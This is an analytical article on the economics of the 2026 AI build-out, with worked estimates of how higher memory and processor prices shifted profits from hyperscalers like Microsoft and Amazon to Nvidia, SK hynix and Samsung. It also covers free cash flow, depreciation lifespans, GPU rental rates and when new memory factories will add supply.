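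SK hynix's quarterly revenue rose by 80.2 trillion won over the year and its costs by 8.2 trillion, so its operating profit rose by 72 trillion. Counterpoint estimates that the industry shipped about 4% more memory. If SK hynix did the same, the extra volume would have added only about 1 trillion won of revenue at the old prices. Higher prices would account for the other 79 trillion, which is more than the whole increase in profit.

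The result barely depends on the 4%. SK hynix's costs rose by 63%. If that were entirely because it sold 63% more memory at the same cost per unit, the extra sales would have added about 7 trillion won of profit at the old prices. Higher prices would still account for the other 65 trillion, or 90% of the increase in profit.

"Price" here means average revenue per unit of memory, so it also rises when a company sells more of its expensive products. SK hynix sold more HBM4 and data center drives, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The calculation therefore overstates how much prices rose for the same products.

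Samsung's memory revenue grew to 5.3 times its year-earlier level, and SK hynix's grew to 4.3 times. If both shipped 4% more memory than a year earlier, their average prices were about 5.1 and 4.1 times as high, compared with an industry average of 4.5. One likely reason for the difference is that SK hynix relies more on HBM, whose prices did not rise with other memory prices in 2026.

Hyperscalers paid only part of this extra profit. The estimates in the previous section imply that large cloud companies account for 26% (SemiAnalysis) or 47% (TrendForce) of memory revenue. If they paid the same share of the $126 billion increase in the two makers' profit, they paid between $33 billion and $59 billion for the quarter. Buyers of phones, PCs and cars, and other companies that buy servers, paid the rest.

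### Nvidia's markup

Nvidia's gross profit doubled from $41.8 billion to $86.7 billion, while its gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. At the old margin, gross profit would still have reached $85 billion, so about 96% of the increase came from higher revenue.

That revenue could have come from selling more processors, better ones or the same ones at higher prices. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of volume shipments. But Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia did not say how many it shipped or give their average price.

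Prices can rise even when a chipmaker's margin stays the same. Suppose a $30,000 processor costs $7,500 to make, a gross margin of 75%, and the HBM in it then becomes $2,000 more expensive. If Nvidia adds exactly $2,000 to the price, its profit per processor is unchanged, but its margin falls to about 70%. To keep the margin at 75%, it would have to charge $38,000. Of the $8,000 increase, $2,000 would cover the more expensive memory and Nvidia would keep the other $6,000.

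Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. This suggests Nvidia is not adding its full markup to every cost increase, although new products also tend to cost more to make at first. 中财网's *直击英伟达财报电话会* (2026) attributes the small fall in the latest quarter's margin to early production of Rubin. At a margin of 71.5%, gross profit would still rise to about $93 billion, partly because the quarter has an extra week.

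The other quarter of Nvidia's revenue, about $29 billion, covers production costs, including payments to the makers of HBM and to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's processors. TSMC's revenue from the processors in these sales was therefore less than $29 billion, while Nvidia's gross profit on those sales was $87 billion.

The operating profits of Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix, unlike their revenues, can be added without double-counting, because each company deducts what it pays its suppliers.

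More of Nvidia's money will go to memory makers in future years. During the quarter, its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

Hyperscalers accounted for less than half of the growth in Nvidia's data center sales in the latest quarter. They bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, up 71%, according to 第一财经's *回应黄仁勋离任原因、给出强劲增长预期* (2026). Other customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies, bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. The increases were about $25 billion and $31 billion, respectively. Some of the other customers' spending still comes indirectly from hyperscalers, since Microsoft and others rent processors from neoclouds.

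Nvidia supports some of these other customers financially. It will guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is to rent about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity under 20-year leases. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, with the first expected in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. If OpenAI failed to pay, the guarantees could cost Nvidia some of what it had earned from the project.

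### Jefferies: capex as a share of cash flow

In early May 2026, the brokerage Jefferies argued that DRAM makers were gaining pricing power while the hyperscalers' finances were strained. It projected that the four largest American hyperscalers would spend 92% of their operating cash flow on capex in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to ANI's *AI capex boom strains hyperscalers' cash flow* (2026). It also estimated that 28% of their operating cash flow would go to DRAM.

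The 28% is calculated from Jefferies' assumption that memory makes up 30% of capex, since 30% of 92% is about 28%. With TrendForce's share of 47%, the result would be 43%. The calculation also treats all memory as DRAM, although hyperscalers buy NAND flash too.

Jefferies' figures can be used to estimate how much higher memory prices contributed to the rise in capex from 41% of cash flow in 2023 to 92%. If average DRAM prices had doubled, the price increase would account for half of the 28 points, and capex without it would be 78% of cash flow. If prices had tripled, that figure would be about 73%. In both cases, most of the rise since 2023 came from factors other than higher memory prices, chiefly the decision to build much more.

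The ratio measures the share of its operating cash flow that a company spends on capex, not the return on that spending. It can rise sharply even while cash flow grows. If a company's operating cash flow doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion while its capex rose from $41 billion to $184 billion, its ratio would go from 41% to 92%, as in Jefferies' projection. Whether the new data centers will earn enough depends on revenue that mostly arrives later.

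The 92% is also a forecast from early May, so it does not reflect the increases Amazon and Alphabet made to their capex plans in July. Higher cloud revenue could have raised operating cash flow, the other part of the ratio, above what Jefferies expected.

### Bank of America's "generational transfer"

In July 2026, Bank of America analysts wrote that "a generational transfer in free cash flow is taking place" from hyperscalers to chipmakers. Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer* quotes the phrase and adds the objection that one company's spending is always another company's revenue.

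The objection is correct about revenue, but a supplier's profit from the same spending can vary widely. Suppose a unit of memory sells for $100 and costs $60 to make. A buyer then spends $300, either on three units at that price or on one unit at three times the price. If the unit cost stays the same, the supplier makes $120 in the first case and $240 in the second, before tax and the supplier's own investment.

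| Purchase | Units of memory | Buyer pays | Supplier's costs | Supplier keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original order | 1 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Three times as much memory | 3 | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| Same memory at triple the price | 1 | $300 | $60 | $240 |

The buyer's free cash flow falls by $200 in both of the last two rows. When the buyer purchases more memory, $120 of the extra money pays for wages, materials and electricity, and the supplier keeps $80. The buyer also ends up with three times as much memory. When only the price rises, the supplier keeps the full $200 and the buyer gets no extra memory.

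If a buyer's free cash flow falls while its supplier's rises, that is weak evidence of a lasting transfer of wealth, because both happen in any investment boom. Free cash flow deducts the full cost of a server when the buyer pays for it and does not count the server as an asset. Amazon, for example, was expected to have free cash flow of about minus $12 billion in 2026 but still end the year with more than $100 billion in cash.

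SK hynix's revenue rose by 80 trillion won, and it kept 72 trillion (90%) of that as operating profit. In the table, the supplier keeps 40% of the extra revenue when volume rises (second row) and 100% when only the price does (third row), so SK hynix's results are much closer to the third row. Bank of America's claim therefore holds up well for memory. Nvidia kept about 71% of its extra revenue as operating profit, but it had already kept 63% of its revenue a year earlier, so selling more at similar margins could explain most of that.

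### Do companies that sell AI models gain more?

Commentators associate Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, with the rival view that from 2026 the gains go to companies that sell AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies buy or rent computing power and charge customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If a contract fixes the price they pay for computing power, and better software then produces more tokens from the same machines, they can keep the extra revenue.

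Edison Lee, who leads China technology research at Jefferies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that computing, memory and power were becoming more expensive, so "sustainable profitability is far away for pure model players".

In late 2026, falling token prices and rising processor rents put pressure on companies that sell AI models. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May and that the rent for Nvidia's B300 processors had risen by more than 60% since their launch. She said some customers were renewing leases on much older Hopper processors at up to twice the original price.

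Suppose a model developer's token prices fall by 60% and its rent rises by 60%. It needs four times as many tokens from each processor to keep rent at the same share of revenue (1.6 ÷ 0.4). If its rent stays fixed, it needs 2.5 times as many. In Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year and computing capacity grew 2.6 times, which implies an improvement of about 1.8 times per unit of computing. More efficient models could provide the remaining improvement. A developer whose prices fell by less than the average would need a smaller improvement.

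Revenue can rise even when token prices fall. Kress cited data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, whose weekly token volume had grown to 3.5 times its level three months earlier. If token prices on OpenRouter had fallen by 60% over those three months, revenue would still have risen by 40%. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and the growth could be mostly in cheap models.

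Kress also gave an example in which a one-gigawatt AI data center brings in nearly $50 billion of revenue a year. This is a supplier's assumption, which she used to explain the value of getting Nvidia's systems running sooner. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running such a site at about $8.5 billion. That would leave more than $40 billion for the data center's operator and the model developer to divide, so model companies could gain a lot, though they also have to pay for research and for training new models.

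Model companies and chipmakers can be compared by operating profit. Combined quarterly operating profit at Nvidia, Samsung and SK hynix rose by about $167 billion over the year. Subtracting Epoch AI's cost figure from Kress's revenue figure leaves a profit of about $10 billion per gigawatt each quarter. Model developers would have needed about 16 additional gigawatts to match the chipmakers' gain, even if they had no research costs and the operators kept none of the profit.

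The chipmakers therefore gained more in 2026, unless model developers' profits rose extraordinarily. The claim about model companies is easier to defend as a prediction about who will keep the next dollar of revenue. A developer that went from losing $1 billion a quarter to earning $4 billion would have improved much faster than any chipmaker, but would still earn about a twentieth of what Nvidia does.

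Kress expected the leading model developers to provide 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2027, so some of what customers pay for AI models becomes Nvidia's profit.

### Share prices and timing

Many accounts of the transfer begin with chipmakers' share prices, which reflect what investors expect the companies to earn in future. A company's shares can therefore fall in a quarter when its profit rises sharply.

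SK hynix's operating profit in July to September was 632% higher than a year earlier, but only about 8% higher than brokerages had forecast, according to Nam's figures. Investors had already allowed for most of the increase, so the results justified a change in the share price closer to 8%. If profit had risen by 550%, the shares might well have fallen, even though the company would still have been earning far more from hyperscalers than before.

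Share prices also react to events that have nothing to do with past sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, resigned five days before the company published its November results. Investors had to reassess Nvidia's future, but his resignation did not change what hyperscalers had paid for processors up to October. Using share prices as evidence of a transfer of profit also risks circular reasoning, because investors may have bought chip shares in the belief that the transfer was happening.

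A second mistake is to compare a supplier's profit on a machine with the buyer's profit before the machine has done much work. The supplier records its profit when it delivers the machine, and the buyer earns its profit gradually over the machine's life.

Suppose a supplier sells a $120,000 server at a 75% gross margin. The buyer uses it for five years and earns $35,000 a year from it after running costs. The supplier records $90,000 of gross profit in the quarter of delivery. In the server's first full quarter of use, the buyer earns $8,750 and deducts $6,000 of depreciation, leaving $2,750. On those quarterly figures, the supplier's gain looks about 33 times as large as the buyer's. Over the five years the buyer makes $55,000, so the supplier's gain is only about 1.6 times as large.

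Servers can go into use quickly. Kress said large cloud companies had Vera Rubin systems running within about a month, compared with two months for the previous generation. Buildings take much longer, so a hyperscaler can spend heavily on a site for two years before it earns anything there.

Timing can also make buyers look better off than they are. Depreciation lags purchases, so a hyperscaler that overpaid for new servers can still see its profit hold up in the same quarter that a memory maker reports a record profit.

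## How to judge whether hyperscalers' returns are falling

By Fitzgerald's count, the big four's combined free cash flow in the year to September 2026 was 70% lower than a year earlier, yet Microsoft's operating margin rose slightly. Free cash flow makes a company look worse while it is building, and operating margin reflects the cost of expensive equipment only gradually. Return on invested capital measures returns more directly, but outsiders have to estimate it.

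### What higher prices do to a return

Without higher prices, the purchases in Microsoft's April forecast would have cost about $165 billion instead of $190 billion. Suppose the purchases earn $16.5 billion a year, which would be a 10% return on $165 billion. If Microsoft pays $190 billion, its return is about 8.7%.

That result includes the extra capital but not the extra depreciation. Spreading the $25 billion over six years adds about $4.2 billion a year to depreciation. If the $16.5 billion profit was calculated using the old depreciation, the extra charge reduces it to $12.3 billion and the return to 6.5%. Both percentages are before tax.

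To earn 10% on $190 billion after the extra depreciation, Microsoft would need about $6.7 billion more a year from its customers. Azure, its cloud business, brought in $33.2 billion in July to September 2026, as Bishop reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). At that rate, $6.7 billion is about 5% of a year's Azure revenue. But Microsoft cannot raise the price of every contract at once. If a quarter of Azure's revenue came up for repricing in a year, those customers would have to pay about 20% more.

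### Why cash flow falls first

A company's free cash flow falls as soon as it pays for equipment. If Microsoft paid the extra $25 billion evenly between July and December 2026, its free cash flow for the year would be $25 billion lower. Its profit would be only about $1 billion lower, because the average machine would have been in use for only three months. The remaining $24 billion or so would reduce profit by about $4.2 billion in each of the next five years and $3.1 billion in 2032.

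If prices stay high, the extra depreciation accumulates. A company that pays an extra $25 billion every year raises its annual depreciation by another $4.2 billion each year, until it is $25 billion higher after six years.

*Big tech's AI spending test* (Brianto, 2026) gives the companies' operating cash flow and spending on property and equipment for January to March 2026. The first free cash flow column below is operating cash flow minus that spending. The 2025 capex figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates.

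| $ billion | Capex, July–September 2025 | Capex, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, January–March 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 36.1 | 78.7 | −18.2 | Negative |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 10.1 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 12.4 | Negative |
| Total | 114.4 | 210.2 | 20.1 | |

Microsoft's free cash flow in July to September 2025 was $25.7 billion, according to VectorShift, so it fell by 28% over the year. Alphabet's averaged about $18 billion a quarter in 2025. It was negative in July to September 2026 because of data center spending, a European Commission fine and the inventory Alphabet built up for sales of its TPU systems.

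The four companies' combined free cash flow was $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025, $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 and $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Each new quarter replaces the same quarter of the previous year in the twelve-month total, so the drop since June means the four generated $88 billion less in July to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Microsoft accounts for $7 billion of that difference and the other three for $81 billion.

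Higher capex explains the fall. The four companies' capex rose $96 billion from a year earlier, although some of the increase was leases they had not yet paid for.

Higher component prices explain much less of the fall in free cash flow. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have indicated price effects of about $25 billion, $20 billion and $5–10 billion for 2026, or $50–55 billion in all. Twelve-month free cash flow fell by $147 billion, so even if the companies had paid the full $50–55 billion by September, it would account for just over a third of the fall. The share since 2025 could be larger, because Alphabet has given no figure and Amazon and Meta measured price effects against plans they made in 2026.

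### Epoch AI's projection and what happened

Before these results, Epoch AI projected that the combined free cash flow of the big four hyperscalers and Oracle would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted exponential trends to quarterly data from April 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to March 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%.

Brianto's figures for the big four give nearly the same date. From January to March, the companies spent $130.6 billion on property and equipment, or 87% of their $150.7 billion in operating cash flow. If Epoch AI's trends continue, that share would grow by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23) and reach 100% in late July, a little over five months after the middle of the quarter.

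The combined projection seems to have been right. The four companies' total free cash flow would have stayed positive in July to September 2026 only if they had generated more than $88 billion in the same quarter of 2025. That is very unlikely, because $88 billion is 42% of their free cash flow for all of 2025. Including Oracle would lower the total further, because its capex already exceeded its operating cash flow. The $62.4 billion is still positive only because it includes earlier quarters.

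Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It projected that free cash flow would turn negative at Amazon at about the time of the analysis, at Alphabet around the first quarter of 2027, at Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and at Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028. Alphabet's turned negative about two quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's about a year earlier. Either could turn positive again, because a single quarter can differ from the trend.

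Epoch AI describes its projection as a simple extension of past trends and does not model revenue from new data centers. The projected crossover falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the start date used for the cash flow trend, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last three months of the year, so the total could briefly recover in the next results.

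A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative. Alphabet reported a $26.2 billion profit for the quarter in which its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

### Operating margin

Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion for July to September 2026, a margin of 50%. The growth rates in the same release imply a margin of about 49% a year earlier.

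Meta's margin was 41% from January to March 2026, according to Brianto. On Microsoft's April call, Jefferies analyst Brent Thill pointed out that Google and Amazon had reported higher margins that day too. So in the spring, AI spending showed no sign of reducing margins at the three big cloud companies.

Depreciation explains part of this. Even a full year of the extra $4.2 billion in depreciation would be only 1.3% of the $331 billion in revenue Microsoft reported for the year to June 2026. That would lower a 45% margin to about 43.7%, and other changes in the business can easily hide an effect of that size.

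Microsoft's operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, rose 6% in July to September while its revenue rose 19%, according to AlphaSense. The company had cut its headcount by 2% in the year to June.

Gross margin excludes those expenses but includes the cost of running data centers, so it better reflects the effect of expensive equipment. Microsoft's cloud gross margin fell to 66% over the year, and the company expected about 65% for October to December. Microsoft attributed the fall to Azure's growing share of its sales, and Azure's own margins improved.

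Microsoft forecasts that its company-wide cost of goods sold will rise 26–27% in October to December, and revenue 18–19%. The midpoints imply a gross margin of about 66%, two percentage points lower than a year earlier. Operating expenses would rise 9%, so operating margin would fall less than gross margin. Hood said in July that Microsoft's operating margin would fall by less than one percentage point in the year to June 2027.

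### Return on invested capital

A company's return on capital falls when its capital grows faster than its profit, even if its margin holds steady. Suppose a company has revenue of $100, after-tax operating profit of $36 and capital of $120, so its return is 30%. If revenue grows to $120 at the same margin, profit rises to $43.20. But if capital grows to $180 over the same period, the return drops to 24%.

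The big four do not include this measure in their quarterly results. Analysts calculate it themselves, and their answers differ because they treat cash, leases and past acquisitions differently. The figures above are enough for a rough estimate of Microsoft's return on new capital.

Microsoft's quarterly operating income rose by about $8 billion between July–September 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. That is $32 billion a year, or about $25.5 billion after tax at 20%. If Microsoft spent about as much in October–December 2025 as in the previous quarter, its capex over those twelve months was about $153 billion. If depreciation and amortization ran at the January–March rate, they totaled about $41 billion, so Microsoft's capital grew by about $112 billion. The extra after-tax profit is about 23% of that increase in capital.

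A 23% return on new capital is high, but it still lowers a company's average return if that average was above 23%. In July to September 2025, Microsoft was earning at a rate of about $121 billion a year after tax. Its average return would have been below 23% only if it had more than $525 billion invested, which is over four times its 2025 capex. Microsoft's average return was therefore probably above 23% and has probably started to fall.

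The estimate is rough. Part of the $112 billion is in buildings and equipment that are not yet earning anything, so the return on finished data centers is higher. But some of the extra profit comes from software that needs little new capital, which pushes the estimate up.

Higher prices are part of the reason. If the entire $25 billion fell within those twelve months, excluding it would reduce the growth in capital to $87 billion and raise the return on new capital to about 29%. The actual effect is smaller because Microsoft expected to pay some of the $25 billion after September.

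It is harder to tell whether returns are falling at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta without their balance sheets. Amazon and Alphabet more than doubled their quarterly capex in a year, while Microsoft's grew 30%. Unless their profits are growing much faster than Microsoft's, their returns are probably under more pressure.

### How long AI processors keep earning

These estimates use the companies' own depreciation, which assumes that servers last up to six years. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. He accepts that old processors keep running, but says newer ones do so much more work per watt that rents for the old ones soon stop covering their full cost. If he is right, the companies are overstating their profits.

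Brightman's main example is Nvidia's H100 processor, which went on sale in 2022. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports that in Brightman's model an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%. Profit is what remains after depreciation, running costs and an 8% yearly charge for capital, and the return is that profit as a percentage of the processor's remaining value in the accounts.

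Brightman depreciates the processor over five years, so the two percentages imply a purchase price of about $32,500. At the start of the fourth year the processor is worth 40% of that, or $13,000, and the year's depreciation is $6,500. He assumes customers rent it for 60% of the hours in a year, so each dollar of hourly rent brings in $5,256 a year.

The fourth-year loss depends on a rent of less than $1 an hour. Brightman explains in his notes that this was a 2026 spot-market price, and that index rates and hyperscalers' on-demand rates were still $2–3 in December 2025. At $1 an hour, the loss he calculates implies running costs of about $2,100 a year. The table changes only his rent assumption.

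| H100 rent per hour | Where the rent comes from | Revenue in year four | Profit after all costs | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | Brightman's spot price, rounded up | $5,300 | −$4,400 | −34% |
| $2.00 | Bottom of the December 2025 range | $10,500 | $800 | 6% |
| $2.74 | Actual rentals, October 2026 | $14,400 | $4,700 | 36% |
| $3.28 | Cloud rental rate, September 2026 | $17,200 | $7,600 | 58% |

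An H100 breaks even at a rental rate of about $1.84 an hour. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a September rate of $3.28 from the trading platform Ornn, up 22% from a month earlier. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an October rate of $2.74. At either rate, an H100 bought in early 2023 was still making money in its fourth year.

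The model also seems to overstate the early profits. To make $36,000 in its second year, the processor would have to rent for about $8.50 an hour even with no running costs, but Brightman puts the 2024 peak near $8. Both problems make the H100's decline look steeper than it was.

High rents in 2026 do not show that processors will keep earning for six years. 정 attributes the increase in rents to a shortage of newer processors, so rents could fall quickly when more arrive. Over the 30 days before the September figure, the H100's rate ranged from the mid-$2s to more than $3. Brightman points out that a data center with a fixed power supply may replace an old processor that still makes money, because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity.

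Some estimates of useful life are shorter still. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who expected heavily used GPUs to last one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. The active rental market for H100s makes a three-year maximum hard to believe, although rents do not show how many H100s have failed.

Amazon's Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to shareholders that the company's chips, servers and network equipment last five to six years. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* suggests why hyperscalers might get that many years of use from their equipment when specialized AI companies do not. A hyperscaler can use its newest processors for the most demanding training and move older ones to its many other jobs, such as video processing and internal analysis.

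According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the three largest cloud companies had raised the lifespan they assume for servers from three or four years to six by 2023, before most of the AI spending. If the equipment in Microsoft's forecast lasts only three years, the extra $25 billion adds $8.3 billion a year to its true costs instead of $4.2 billion.

Brightman also estimates that, if hardware has a three-year life, only about $215 billion of a projected $650 billion of capex in 2026 adds to the companies' capital, and he argues that the rest replaces obsolete hardware. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Capex was $250 billion in 2024, and his estimate for a two-year life implies about $400 billion in 2025. Subtracting a third of each year's capex from 2024 to 2026, about $433 billion in total, from the 2026 capex leaves $217 billion.

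That calculation has two weaknesses. Half of the $433 billion is a full year's depreciation on equipment bought during 2026, which had not replaced anything yet. It also depreciates land and buildings over three years. If two thirds of capex is equipment with a three-year life and the rest lasts 25 years, depreciation is about $306 billion and net investment is about $344 billion, or just over half of capex. Brightman's broader point still holds, because much of the spending would go toward offsetting wear and obsolescence.

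### The companies' case: demand, growth and contracts

The companies reply that they are building for existing customers. According to Microsoft's transcript, Hood told analysts in July that demand still exceeded supply and that when engineers freed up capacity, Microsoft could sell it within the same quarter. AlphaSense reports the same shortage in October.

Azure's revenue grew 48% in July to September 2026, up from 43% in the previous quarter. The increase over the same quarter a year earlier was nearly $11 billion, or $43 billion annualized. Microsoft expected growth of 49–50% in October to December, even though some of the capacity it planned to rent had arrived late. According to Fitzgerald, Jassy told investors that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

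Fast growth is good evidence that the new capacity is in use, but weaker evidence of its return, because a company can grow quickly by selling computing too cheaply. Brightman accuses the hyperscalers of doing this. He argues that each company invests to protect its main business from the others, and compares this with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when telecom companies built so much that prices collapsed. In 2026, however, rents for AI processors were rising.

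Microsoft also had $677 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recognized, 73% more than a year earlier but about the same as in June. It expected to recognize about 30% of this, or roughly $200 billion, within twelve months.

A large part depends on OpenAI. In June the total was $678 billion, 84% higher than a year earlier, but excluding OpenAI it was only 25% higher. Even if OpenAI made up none of the earlier total, it must account for at least $218 billion of the June total, or about a third. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for that capacity.

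Long contracts also carry a price risk. A customer that signed for five years in 2025 may pay a rate that Microsoft set when memory was cheap, while Microsoft buys some of the servers for that contract at 2026 prices. Contracted revenue protects Microsoft against empty data centers, but protects its return only if contract prices cover the new costs.

Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so it must recover higher hardware costs through better-performing ads or new products. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse needs a lot of computing power in the near term, and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

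### Are customers paying more?

In July, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked Hood how Microsoft would handle higher component prices without raising its own prices sharply or accepting lower margins. Hood answered that Microsoft was selling much of the new capacity in newer contracts and was "able to have the pricing reflect it". She added that customers who bought their own servers would find the increases even harder to absorb.

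Several smaller cloud companies raised their prices in 2026. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the new on-demand rates that Nebius, a neocloud, introduced on 1 October.

| Nebius on-demand price | Before | From 1 October 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, per hour | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200, per hour | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200, per hour | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
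| B300, per hour | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |
| Memory in one type of ordinary server, per gigabyte-hour | $0.0032 | $0.0045 | 41% |

Memory had the largest percentage increase. Nebius also raised the rental price of the H100, which it may have bought years earlier at a lower cost. Higher rent on machines bought earlier is almost entirely extra profit. A hyperscaler with many older servers can therefore use them to recover some of the money it loses on the high price of new ones.

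France's OVHcloud has more clearly passed on its costs. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reports price increases of up to 87% because of component costs. Most of the increase falls on new orders, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud announces new price rises on surge in memory costs*, while prices for services that customers had been using since 2021–2025 rose by only 2–6%. If a company raises prices by 40% on new orders and 4% on existing services, and new orders are a tenth of its revenue, its average price rises by less than 8%. The largest advertised increase is therefore a poor guide to how much of the extra cost a cloud company has recovered.

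Market rents for newer processors also rose. 정 gives $6.75 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in early September, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 in late November, 41% more. But these two rates may measure different things. In mid-October the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 that customers actually paid, so a difference in method alone could produce much of the apparent increase.

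The evidence for the big four is less direct. According to AlphaSense's summary of Microsoft's October call, revenue per token rose at Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. That could reflect higher prices or customers choosing more expensive models. In June, Microsoft started charging by usage for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and margins improved during the quarter. Both changes help Microsoft recover its costs, but neither shows how much of the $25 billion its customers will pay.

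Microsoft will raise cloud prices in India by up to 15.7% in January 2027. Telecompaper's *Microsoft to raise cloud prices in India, New Zealand from January* attributes the change to exchange rates, so the increase offsets a weaker rupee rather than helping Microsoft pay for memory.

Passing on costs should be easiest while computing is scarce, because customers have few alternatives. Nebius's price increases of 17–21% are well above the 5% average needed to restore the return in the earlier example, and close to the 20% Microsoft would need if it could reprice only a quarter of Azure's revenue. Under late-2026 market conditions, Microsoft could therefore recover the extra cost if enough of its contracts came up for renewal before the shortage ended.

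### Borrowing

A company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares. In October, Microsoft still had positive free cash flow and said it had not yet tapped the debt markets, according to AlphaSense. Jassy said Amazon could fund its plans. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its forecast capex for 2026. However, those commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory.

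In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

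Companies that borrow to cover higher hardware prices also pay interest. A company that borrowed the extra $25 billion at 5% would incur $1.25 billion in interest in the first year, on top of $4.2 billion of depreciation. Operating margin and return on invested capital do not reflect this interest, because both measure profit before interest.

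## How to judge how long high prices will last

Most of the memory factories now under construction will add little output before 2028, so prices will probably stay high through 2027. Prices could then fall by two thirds and memory makers would still be very profitable. Large buyers would benefit slowly, because many have signed contracts that set minimum prices until 2030.

### New factories

In 2026, memory makers had little spare space in their clean rooms, the large halls with filtered air where they produce chips. The table lists the main additions to that space. SK hynix's dates come from Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), and most of Micron's come from its June call with analysts, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. The Singapore and Pyeongtaek dates come from the companies' announcements of those projects.

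| Factory | Owner | Product | Expected timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M15X, South Korea | SK hynix | DRAM, mainly for HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Yongin, first phase, South Korea | SK hynix | DRAM | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | DRAM | Meaningful shipments from mid-2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Singapore | Micron | NAND flash | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |
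| P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | DRAM | Start of operation in 2028 |
| ID2, Idaho | Micron | DRAM | First wafers in late 2028 |

A factory's first wafers add almost nothing to world supply. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) quotes Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, as saying that new factories become gradually more meaningful "starting a few quarters after initial output". Micron's ID1 factory will therefore matter mainly in 2028. Micron also plans to open a plant in Singapore in early 2027 to package HBM, but the plant will stack chips made in other factories, so it won't add to the number of chips made.

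Factories that the makers decided to build because of 2026's prices will start production even later. On Samsung's July call, the head of its memory business said a new factory takes more than three years to reach production, so one approved in autumn 2026 would start in late 2029 or later.

Memory makers are still spending heavily. SK hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Micron invested about $27 billion in its fiscal year ending in early September 2026 and plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of the next fiscal year. Much of Micron's increase pays for buildings, which can't produce anything until the company installs machines in them.

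The makers rarely give output figures for individual factories, but SK hynix expects the industry's DRAM sales volume to grow by about 25% in 2027 and its NAND sales volume by a little under 20% (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Because buyers want more than the makers can produce, these are in effect forecasts of supply.

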